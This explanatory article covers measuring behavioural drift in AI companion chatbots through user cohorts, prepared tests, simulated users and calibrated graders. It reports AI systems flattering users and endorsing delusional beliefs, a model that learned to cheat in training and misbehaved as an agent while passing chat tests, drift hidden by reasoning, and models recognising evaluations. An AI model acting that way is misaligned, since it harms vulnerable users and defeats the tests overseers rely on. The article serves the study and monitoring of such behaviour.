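# Comparing groups of live users to detect behavioural drift in AI companions

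## What can change in an AI companion, and what a cohort is

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance, emotional support or ongoing social talk, whether or not its maker built it for that. Replika and Character.AI are dedicated companion products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, and their makers say that companion use is rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), but even a small share of their very large audience is a lot of people. In a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk with AI for social purposes, analysed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026), 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion and 19.7% named a dedicated app.

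Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend on what kind of use is counted. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which reports a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users, but any of seven purposes was enough to qualify, including amusement and advice on personal matters. In a British survey of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

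Returning users can lose something they value when a companion changes. In Sahandi and Banks's sample, the companions were on average almost 19 months old (with a very wide spread), and their users spent about five and a half hours a week with them. Rainie and Husser (2026), in the full tables of *The Rise of AI Companions*, report that 38% of companion users would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied a Reddit forum for people with romantic AI companions, mostly on ChatGPT, before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The tone of the posts had been slowly improving, but after the switch it began to decline slowly. In interviews, some people said the new model lacked the old one's humour and spontaneity. Others preferred the new model, one of them because the companion had stopped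 flattering.

Forum posts are poor evidence of what changed in a companion's replies, because they come only from people who choose to post and are also affected by other things. For example, the AI Security Institute saw negative posts jump in a Character.AI forum when the service was down. The operator (the company that runs the companion) or an outside auditor can look for changes more directly by comparing what the companion does in conversations with different groups of real users. No published programme appears to do this in full for a companion product. The nearest evidence comes from live tests of social chatbots by Meta and the companion-app maker Chai, OpenAI's measurements of ChatGPT in use, and academic studies of conversations that users donated or held for research.

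### The parts that shape a reply

Suppose a user writes that her colleagues are holding secret meetings to get her dismissed, and nothing she has told the companion supports this. The companion might agree, ask what she has seen, comfort her without taking a side, or push back. How often a companion agrees with unfounded beliefs is worth tracking. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35% of companion users reported something similar, that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

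The rate depends on every part of the deployed system that shapes a reply: the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), the persona settings, the memory, the routing between models and the safety filters. Any of these can change while the companion keeps the same name.

Operators sometimes retrain a model without changing its name. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because it flattered users. Users also control some persona settings. Rainie and Husser found that 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, while 55% had customised nothing. On Character.AI, users write whole characters, so one model produces many behaviours, and an outsider usually cannot see which settings produced a given reply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026)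 uses conversations donated by Character.AI users. The transcripts came without the settings, and the results are averages over many invented characters.

Of the things that can change in an AI companion, memory has the best evidence of an effect on behaviour. A typical memory system extracts a few short notes about the user from a conversation and inserts them into later prompts. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's agreement with a user's mistaken views. They generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken view, then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted. For questions that the model answered correctly with no context, they counted how often it switched to the user's mistaken answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched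 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from the memory system Mem0. With notes from two other memory systems, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. The effect was far smaller on science and medical questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to at most 3.7% with notes.

The likely reason is that the notes keep the user's belief but lose the objection to it. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user had openly taken the mistake back, the rate fell to 6.9%. *PersistBench* (2026), a test set for long-term memory, calls this failure memory-induced sycophancy, where sycophancy means excessive agreement. These were synthetic conversations on questions with an agreed answer, so we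 should not expect the same percentages in a companion app. But switching memory suppliers could plausibly cause a large change in agreement even if the operator left the model unchanged.

Bensal and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt that wraps the stored context and the question. The memory systems' wording alone raised the switching rate on the science questions to 1.84 times its level with ordinary chat wording, and on the moral questions to 1.31 times. An operator's system prompt is a different piece of text, but it reaches the model in the same way, and no operator would announce an edit like an added line asking for more warmth.

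The effect of a given memory also depends on the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, and asked several models for personal advice with and without the profile. With the profile, over-agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. The same stored notes can therefore start or stop affecting a companion's behaviour when the operator changes the model, which is a good reason to measure the deployed system as a whole.

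Routing and filters tend to affect only some conversations. If an operator lowers the threshold at which a distressed message goes to a more cautious model, only the most troubled users get different replies. A safety filter can block a reply or replace it with a stock response. One respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey said the guardrails "changed his way of talking and the whole dynamic" of the relationship.

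### Four changes that go by the name of drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how the deployed system responds to comparable situations. It can run on three different clocks.

An update happens on a particular date and affects everyone who receives the new version, however long they have used the companion. Replies also shift without an update as a relationship lengthens, the memory fills up and the user adjusts the persona. The timing of these changes depends on how long each person has used the companion. In the study by Chu and colleagues, for instance, a chatbot on GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went by. The shortest timescale is a single long conversation, where each turn adds to the text the model reads before it replies. Jain and colleagues found that some models grew more agreeable even when the preceding conversation was synthetic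 and unrelated to the user, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Starting a new chat clears that text but leaves the companion's stored memory in place.

Traffic change, by contrast, is a change in who is talking to the companion or what they bring to it. It can move every figure an operator looks at while the companion behaves exactly as before. In an invented example, users bring two kinds of unfounded belief, mild ones (a friend who replied late must be angry) and grave ones (the neighbours are poisoning the water).

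| | June | July, same behaviour | July, more agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beliefs that are mild | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement with mild beliefs | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| Agreement with grave beliefs | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Agreement overall | 34% | 25% | 34% |

In the middle column, the overall rate drops by nine points even though the companion has not improved. In the last column, the companion agrees with grave beliefs twice as often as in June, but the overall rate does not change. An operator that watched only the bottom row would mistake the first July for an improvement and miss the change in the second.

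The two kinds of change also affect each other. Lee and colleagues interviewed people who had learned to reword their messages to avoid triggering the guardrails. So when a filter becomes stricter, users' messages change too, and part of what looks like a change in the companion comes from users working around the filter.

### The quantity to compare

The way out is to compare like situations with like. The quantity of interest is

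p(a | s, g, t),

the probability that the companion gives a response of type *a* when the user is in situation *s*, for cohort *g* in period *t*. A cohort is a group of users who have something in common, such as the version they received or the month they joined. In the running example, *a* is agreement and *s* is the expression of an unfounded belief. The simplest estimate is a count: of all the turns in which users of that cohort voiced such a belief in that period, the share to which the companion replied by agreeing.

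The overall rate in the table is then a weighted sum,

overall rate = Σ w(s | g, t) × p(a | s, g, t),

where the sum runs over situations and w(s | g, t) is the share of the cohort's turns that fall in situation *s*. Traffic change alters the weights w. Behavioural drift alters p. To look for drift in one cohort, an analyst subtracts p in the earlier period from p in the later one, situation by situation; to compare two cohorts, the analyst does the same within a single period.

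Chu and colleagues estimate a quantity of this form from about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and a study chatbot running on GPT-4.1. They sort each user turn into one of five situations: distress with an outside cause, internal distress, a request for help, the expression of a significant belief, or none of these. They sort replies into seven types, including follow-up questions, emotional validation, agreement with a belief, and a type that combines pushback, boundary-setting and referral to outside help. For each situation, they then compare the probability of each reply type across platforms, kinds of user and weeks.

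Their belief category is close to the running example but wider, since many significant beliefs are well founded and agreeing with those is not a fault. If a category combines mild and grave beliefs, the mix can shift and produce the same illusion as in the table, this time within the category. If categories are very narrow, few conversations fall into each. Even with the broad category, GPT-4.1's estimated probability of agreeing with a belief was 7 percentage points above Character.AI's, with a margin of error that included no difference. The conversations also came from different places: Character.AI users had donated theirs, while the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in a study. Chu and colleagues therefore treat such gaps as differences between datasets and settings rather than attributing them to the platforms alone.

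### Which users to group together

Each way of forming cohorts suits a different question.

| Cohorts by | Groups to compare | Question about the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Version received | Users on the new version and users on the old one, in the same week | Did the update change how often the companion agrees? |
| Sign-up date | Users who joined before the update and users who joined after it | Does the companion agree more with people whose memory and settings date from the old version? |
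| Tenure (time since the user began) | Users in their first week and users in their sixth month, on the same version | Does agreement grow as the relationship lengthens? |
| User characteristics | For example teenagers and adults, or lonelier and less lonely users | Does the change fall harder on some people? |

Tenure is the calendar date minus the sign-up date, so fixing any two of these fixes the third. An analyst who compares users in their first week with users in their sixth month today is also comparing people who signed up this week with people who signed up about half a year ago, who may have joined for different reasons. Following one group of newcomers for six months avoids this problem, but the comparison then includes the effects of every update released in those months.

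Long-standing users differ in other ways too. In Rainie and Husser's tables, 24% of the heaviest AI users had been using AI for three years or more, compared with 7% of the lightest, and 44% of the heaviest users had told their chatbot how to treat them, compared with 4% of the lightest. These figures cover AI use in general, not time with one companion, but they suggest that a raw comparison by tenure would mix any effects of the relationship on the replies with those of heavier use and more elaborate persona settings.

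Grouping users by their characteristics requires information that an operator may not have. Chu and colleagues divided users by psychological risk, using questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness, and separately by the strength of their bond with the chatbot. GPT-4.1's replies to high-risk users contained fewer follow-up questions, a result they call exploratory. Sahandi and Banks also used questionnaires to sort companion users into five profiles, ranging from treating the AI as a useful object to having an intimate bond with it. To form such cohorts, an operator would have to survey its users or infer the answers from their private conversations.

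## What prepared tests catch and what they miss

The simplest way to find out whether a companion has changed is to ask it the same questions again. An operator or auditor writes a set of prompts, sends them to the companion, and passes the replies to a grader, which is a language model or classifier that labels replies for a defined behaviour. They repeat the test after each update. For the running example, the set might contain thirty messages like the one from the woman who believes her colleagues are plotting against her, and the score would be the share of replies that agree with the user. In more elaborate prepared tests, a second language model plays the user so that the conversation can run for many turns.

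A prepared test holds the weights w in the sum above fixed. The mix of mild and grave beliefs is the same in June and July because the tester wrote it, so a change in traffic cannot move the score. Nobody has to read a private conversation. The tester also decides how often dangerous situations come up, which matters most for rare ones. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes acute crisis among the 17 scenarios in its test of companion chatbots. Public collections of real chats contain few examples of chatbot behaviours such as claiming a romantic bond with the user, so *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) uses 140 generated conversations for each of 15 behaviours, plus 140 neutral ones.

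### From repeated questions to a calibrated test

Researchers were running prepared tests on ChatGPT within months of its release. *ChatLog* (2023) describes sending the same 1,000 questions to the model behind ChatGPT three times a day, to offset the randomness in its answers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at this. GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions.

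Critics objected that the comparison confused changed behaviour with lost ability. Chen and colleagues themselves attributed part of the drop to GPT-4 responding less readily to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and a model that skips those steps can fail a question it is still able to answer. For a companion, behaviour matters more than ability, because a user whose companion has turned curt isn't helped by the model still being able to be warm. But the distinction matters when choosing a fix. If a companion agrees with unfounded beliefs more often, the model may have become worse at recognising them, or it may recognise them and agree anyway. A change to the system prompt is more likely to help in the second case.

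These early comparisons also did not establish how small a change they could detect. A change from 34% one month to 38% the next may be chance, since language models' answers vary and graders make mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure the smallest detectable change. Kaplan tested whether bare models, not companion products, decline options that would expand their own resources or access beyond what their task needs ("self-interest"), accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests.

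The first two sets have 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question. A grader decides whether each reply counts as aligned, and drift is the difference between two versions, taken question by question:

D = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ,new − aᵢ,old),

where aᵢ is the share of aligned replies to question *i* and *n* is the number of questions. Pairing the answers in this way removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan counts questions, not paraphrases, when working out the margin of error.

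Kaplan used a null test to check that the method finds no difference when nothing has changed. Each model answered every question twice, and the two samples were compared. Across 40 model configurations, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The difference exceeded its margin of error in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance alone would produce. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2% to 16% from the grader, so an operator who wants more precision should add questions before paying for a better grader.

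Kaplan then produced drift of known strength by further training two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The baseline was the same model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of extra training.

The smallest drift such a test will detect four times out of five is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions on self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that already gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that started at around 85% or 63%.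 With 35 questions on harmful requests and no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. So an operator who reruns 30 prompts after an update and sees no change has ruled out only fairly large changes.

The most surprising result concerns the reasoning that Qwen3.5-9B can write out before it answers, which an operator can switch off. The table gives the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, for the same trained models with reasoning on and off.

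| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful was indistinguishable from one trained on correct advice. Yet its internal activations, which Kaplan measured separately, had moved about 70% of the way towards those of the fully harmful version. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) hid about four-fifths of the drift at that dose. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, may have changed mainly the model's direct answers, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect again. Either way, a companion could pass its tests with reasoning on, then show the drift to users when the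 operator shortens or disables reasoning to save money.

Averaging can also hide drift. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful version's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18. An operator who tracks one overall "safety score" for a companion could miss a change of that size. Kaplan's figures come from two small models and deliberately induced drift, so they are more useful for planning a test than for predicting how a commercial companion will behave. Even the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and an outside auditor cannot control this variation.

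### ChatGPT-5 under one name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change in ChatGPT-5 during the autumn of 2025, using a test close to the running example. A language model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user who opens with an odd idea, such as a sense that overheard snippets of conversation answer the user's thoughts, and keeps talking for 20 turns. Graders check each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing the subject to something safer and referral to outside help), and score the strength of each from 1 to 3.

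In October the team ran 14 such conversations with ChatGPT-5 through the API, the connection software developers use. It compared them with mid-August conversations from SpiralBench, the benchmark the test is built on. Both sets had the same openings and the same model name. Harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour by about ten to one in August, but protective behaviour was ahead by a similar margin in October.

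Those figures come from GPT-5's grades. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found protective behaviour ahead by only about 2.6 to 1. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and nobody ran a null test. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a difference in procedure probably didn't cause the reversal. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI replaced the model behind the name. According to its documentation, the name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses.

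Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the chat interface, where research assistants had to copy every message by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, and it referred the user to outside help about one-fortieth as often. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. An auditor using only the API would have found that harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, but it fell by a factor of 3.3 in the chat interface, which is what users see. A prepared test that does not run on the full deployed system can detect a large change but get its size wrong.

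### Situations nobody wrote down

A prepared test estimates the probability of a given response only in situations its writers thought of. If an update makes a companion jealous when the user mentions a new friend, but no test prompt mentions one, the score stays the same.

Even a carefully designed test can leave out situations that occur in real use. Liu and colleagues designed CompanionBench from 25 theories in psychology and counselling, then checked the design against tens of thousands of real conversations with identifying details removed. They found that the design had missed one type of situation and divided another too finely. The real conversations were also heavily skewed towards partner relationships and young women, so the team rebalanced them to make the test cover every scenario. Rebalancing is sensible for a test of skills, but it means the overall score does not estimate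 how often users encounter a behaviour.

A fixed set of test prompts can also become less useful as developers train models on similar prompts. Kaplan recounts a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

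### Shared memory and user-made personas

People can keep a companion for well over a year, but a prepared test usually starts with no earlier conversations. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep earlier conversations from affecting later ones, so they could not test memory.

Testers can add some memory to a prepared test, as Bensal and colleagues did with notes extracted from synthetic conversations. This works well for comparing memory suppliers, but it does not reproduce a year of notes that pile up, go out of date and contradict one another. Thin invented histories may also fail to trigger an effect that real ones would. Jain and colleagues found that models came to mirror a user's outlook only when they could infer it accurately from the context.

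Some memory faults cannot be found with any prompt. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, built a companion called Lita and ran it for a month with nine colleagues. Two of its three memory layers never merged new observations with earlier ones, because the code split text at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. The store of observations about users discarded 73.6% of what it collected. A test that places notes directly in the prompt would have bypassed the fault. The users did not expose it either, and rated Lita's memory at or above the midpoint of the scale. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault by checking the system's logs and code, which usually only an operator can do.

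User-made personas raise a similar problem. A test of the default persona fits users who customise nothing, but Character.AI hardly has a default. An operator could rerun its prompts on the hundred most popular characters, but there seems to be no published measurement of how well drift in some personas predicts drift in others. CompanionBench offers only a hint that the prediction may be poor. Among the 28 chatbots it tested, those built for role-play ranked near the bottom, so a chatbot can be good at staying in character without being good at supporting a user. However, the test compared different models rather than one model in different roles.

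### Simulated users who do not act like people

Long prepared conversations need someone to play the user, and language models do this imperfectly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people carrying out 165 customer-service tasks with 31 user simulators. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to human behaviour and judgement, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly where people would object. In a similar retail test, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on the simulator, and that simulators were least accurate at representing speakers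 of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Ordinary chats show much the same pattern as customer service, which is some way from companionship. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real conversations about specific tasks, some about mental health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users in general also gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users. The seventh simulator, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote 90 words and came closest to real behaviour on most measures.

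A simulator that is merely too talkative may do little harm to drift detection. It is equally talkative before and after the update, so much of the error should cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The error does not cancel if simulated users react differently from people to the behaviour that has changed.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected 1,777 replies from ChatGPT logs in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's claim, and compared the user's real next message with a simulated one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1% of each. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim judged incorrect, real users objected 12% of the time and the simulator 58%, sometimes correcting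 the belief of the user it was simulating.

In the running example, this could hide most of the damage from an update that makes the companion agree more readily that the colleagues are plotting. A real user will usually accept the support and build on it, and the conversation may get steadily worse. A simulated user of this kind will often object, which gives the companion a reason to back down. Other simulators in Huang's study, a second GPT model and two Claude models, responded to the difference between challenge and endorsement much more as people do, although they pushed back far too often overall. A tester can check a simulator against real conversations before relying on it.

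Some evidence also favours simulation. *SimulatorArena* (2025) presents simulators as an effective, low-cost substitute for people when the conversation has a task to complete. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four models about several subjects, including their emotional wellbeing, and then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each person. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, but picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. (People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.) The simulated users also gave less weight than people did to a model's efforts to build a relationship with them. Simulation may therefore be good enough to predict which of two versions people will prefer overall.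 It is a weak guide to which users a change will affect, and the lower weight it gives to relationship-building is a particular concern for companies that sell companionship.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass no matter how carefully the tester calculates the margin of error. Prepared prompts can be easy to recognise as tests. On average, two graders rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Simulated users can be easy to recognise too. In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user apparently kept typing while riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 went along with it.

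It is less clear how much this distorts results. In Kaplan's experiments, answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, and the condition in which the model mentioned being tested most often (on 75% of questions) produced no drift. That is reassuring for drift that arises as a side effect of training, but Kaplan did not test a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. Kaplan notes that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. One defence is to draw questions unpredictably from real use, and OpenAI has measured how often its models recognise a test when the material comes from real conversations.

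### Where live data is needed, and where it fails

Only live data can show drift in situations that no tester foresaw, or drift that appears when a new model is run with a year of somebody's actual memories or a character that a user wrote. It is also needed to show changes that build up as the user and the companion react to each other, such as when people learn to word their messages to get past a stricter filter. Live data is the only source for the weights w, and so for how many people a change reaches. A prepared test might show that agreement with grave beliefs has doubled, but the operator needs real conversations to learn whether ten or ten thousand users a week voice such beliefs.

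Very rare dangers, such as encouragement of suicide or help with planning violence, have to stay in the prepared test, with enough different questions to make a small change visible. Suppose an operator instead used live conversations to find out whether an update had raised the rate of harmful replies to people in acute crisis from 0.4% to 0.9%. By Kaplan's arithmetic, this takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. If one conversation in 10,000 involved such a crisis (an invented figure), the operator would need 40 million conversations with each version. Few companion apps could collect that many before the next update, and some users would already have received the harmful reply.

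## Measuring behaviour in conversations and telling change from noise

To measure how often a companion agrees with unfounded beliefs, an operator needs to label both the user's situation and the companion's type of reply in each exchange. With a single label such as "unhealthy conversation", the operator could not distinguish a change in users' situations from drift in the companion's behaviour.

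In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 graders for signs of emotional involvement. Twelve of them examine only the user's messages and six only ChatGPT's. In a 28-day trial with 981 people, some participants had a voice mode whose system prompt made it more engaging, and others had a more neutral one. The engaging voice showed more emotional cues than the neutral one, but the users' messages did not follow the same pattern, a difference that a single label for both sides would have obscured.

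### From a conversation to a rate

Measuring behaviour starts with written definitions, including rules for borderline cases. Chu and colleagues' five situations and seven reply types are one possible scheme. The definitions must also specify how much of the conversation the grader sees. Whether a belief is unfounded may depend on something the user wrote days earlier, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that show only across several turns or separate conversations. It is better to leave out what came after the reply, since a user's delight or anger could sway the grader's view of the reply.

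Few operators can afford to grade every turn, so they grade a sample. A plain random sample works for common situations but contains few rare ones. Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's solution. An existing safety model gives every item a risk score, and riskier items have a higher chance of entering the daily sample. The analysis corrects for this by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be drawn, so an item that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts one-tenth as much. The method raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times without biasing the estimate. The risk score affects only which items are graded, so if it becomes less accurate,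 the margin of error widens but the estimated rate stays right on average.

Phang and colleagues saved money in another way. Five broad graders first checked each conversation for themes such as loneliness, and the detailed graders ran only if a related theme turned up. Otherwise the answer was recorded as "no". This method can miss drift. If an update made a companion use pet names in chats about cooking, for example, the broad graders might find nothing emotional and the pet names would go uncounted. An operator can look for such changes by running the detailed graders on a random sample of the conversations that the broad ones rejected.

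The last step is to combine the labelled turns into a figure for the cohort. Counting a user as affected if the grader flags any of their messages makes heavy users more likely to be counted by mistake. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a user with 10 harmless messages has a 1% chance of a false flag, and a user with 500 has a 39% chance. An update that only made people chat longer would therefore appear to increase harm. Phang and colleagues used an any-message rule for conversations, noted that it produces false positives in long ones, and ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

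A better figure for the running example is the rate defined earlier, the share of belief turns that get an agreeing reply. The operator can calculate this rate for each user and average the rates, which describes what a typical user gets, or pool all the turns, which describes a typical reply. The two figures can move in opposite directions when a few people write most of the messages, so the operator should choose one before looking at the results.

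### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT

The best-known figures from live use come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), published after an update to GPT-5. They cover a general-purpose chatbot that most users do not treat as a companion.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
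| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired replies in a hard prepared test, previous GPT-5 and new | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

The top two rows describe users, so a change in traffic alone could shift them. Their values in the last column mean that about 0.15% of people active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Only the other three rows, which describe replies, are directly relevant to behavioural drift.

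Even those rows give three sizes for roughly the same improvement. The live estimate compares the new model with the mid-August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The prepared test uses cases chosen because models tend to fail them, so its error rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. The live figure is the relevant one for an operator tracking its own companion, but OpenAI published neither the underlying rates nor a margin of error.

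OpenAI also warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these, because its definitions and tools keep changing. If the company reported next year that 0.25% of users showed heightened attachment, an outsider could not tell whether the users, the definition or the grader had changed.

### Checking the grader against people

Before trusting a grader, an operator compares its labels with those of people who have read the same turns. But people also disagree with each other. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. No grader can agree closely with all of them, and a small change in the rate of "undesired" replies may depend on whose judgement defined the term.

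*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) validated graders on 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, two dedicated companion products. The graders looked for 14 signs of emotional overreliance, such as a user insisting that only the companion can meet their needs. Three to five people independently labelled each conversation. For the typical sign they agreed 74% of the time, or 0.73 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Open models, run locally to protect the donors, then did well enough on 12 of the 14 signs in at least one set-up. They missed every example of the other two signs, one of which occurred only five times and the other only once. The labels describe users' behaviour, but the same steps would work for a companion's replies.

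Good scores in such a test can mislead, because the test sets contained one positive example for every four negatives. Positives are much rarer in real conversations, where insistence on the companion as the only one appeared in 16 of 12,726 user turns. A hypothetical grader that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would be correct in 80% of its flags on the test set, but in only 2% on the real conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their precision figures as estimates for natural traffic.

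*Who's in Charge?* (2026) takes a similar approach with conversations from a general-purpose assistant. A human labeller rated how far 50 Claude conversations risked disempowering the user, with severe cases deliberately over-represented. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the human's rating on a four-level severity scale in 74% of 350 judgements and came within one level in 96%. Adding severe cases is the only practical way to learn how many of them a grader misses. To learn how often it raises false alarms, the operator also needs labels for a random sample of ordinary conversations.

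Human standards can move as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of AI answers from models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month across all 18. Subtracting the trend in other pairs from unchanged models cut this to about 0.2 points. So an operator that has people label June's conversations in June and December's in December may mistake a change in the labellers' standards for a decline in the AI. Having people label both months in one mixed batch, with the dates hidden, avoids this.

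### When the grader changes

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. If both are known, a correction from epidemiology recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

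Flags come from correct detections and false alarms, so the observed rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) times the share of harmless cases. Solving for the true rate gives the formula.

Suppose 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, and a grader that labels whole users has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It correctly flags 0.12% of users and wrongly flags another 0.10%, so the dashboard shows 0.22%. The table shows how that figure changes if an update lowers the grader's specificity to 99.8%, or if the grader stays the same and the share of users with heightened attachment rises by a fifth.

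| | True rate | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15% | 99.9% | 0.22% |
| Grader updated, users unchanged | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.32% |
| Grader unchanged, attachment rises | 0.18% | 99.9% | 0.24% |

Changing the grader changes the dashboard figure about four times as much as the real rise does. When a behaviour is rare, the measured rate depends almost entirely on the grader's specificity, because there are so many harmless cases it could wrongly flag. Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90% would add only 0.015 points to the starting figure.

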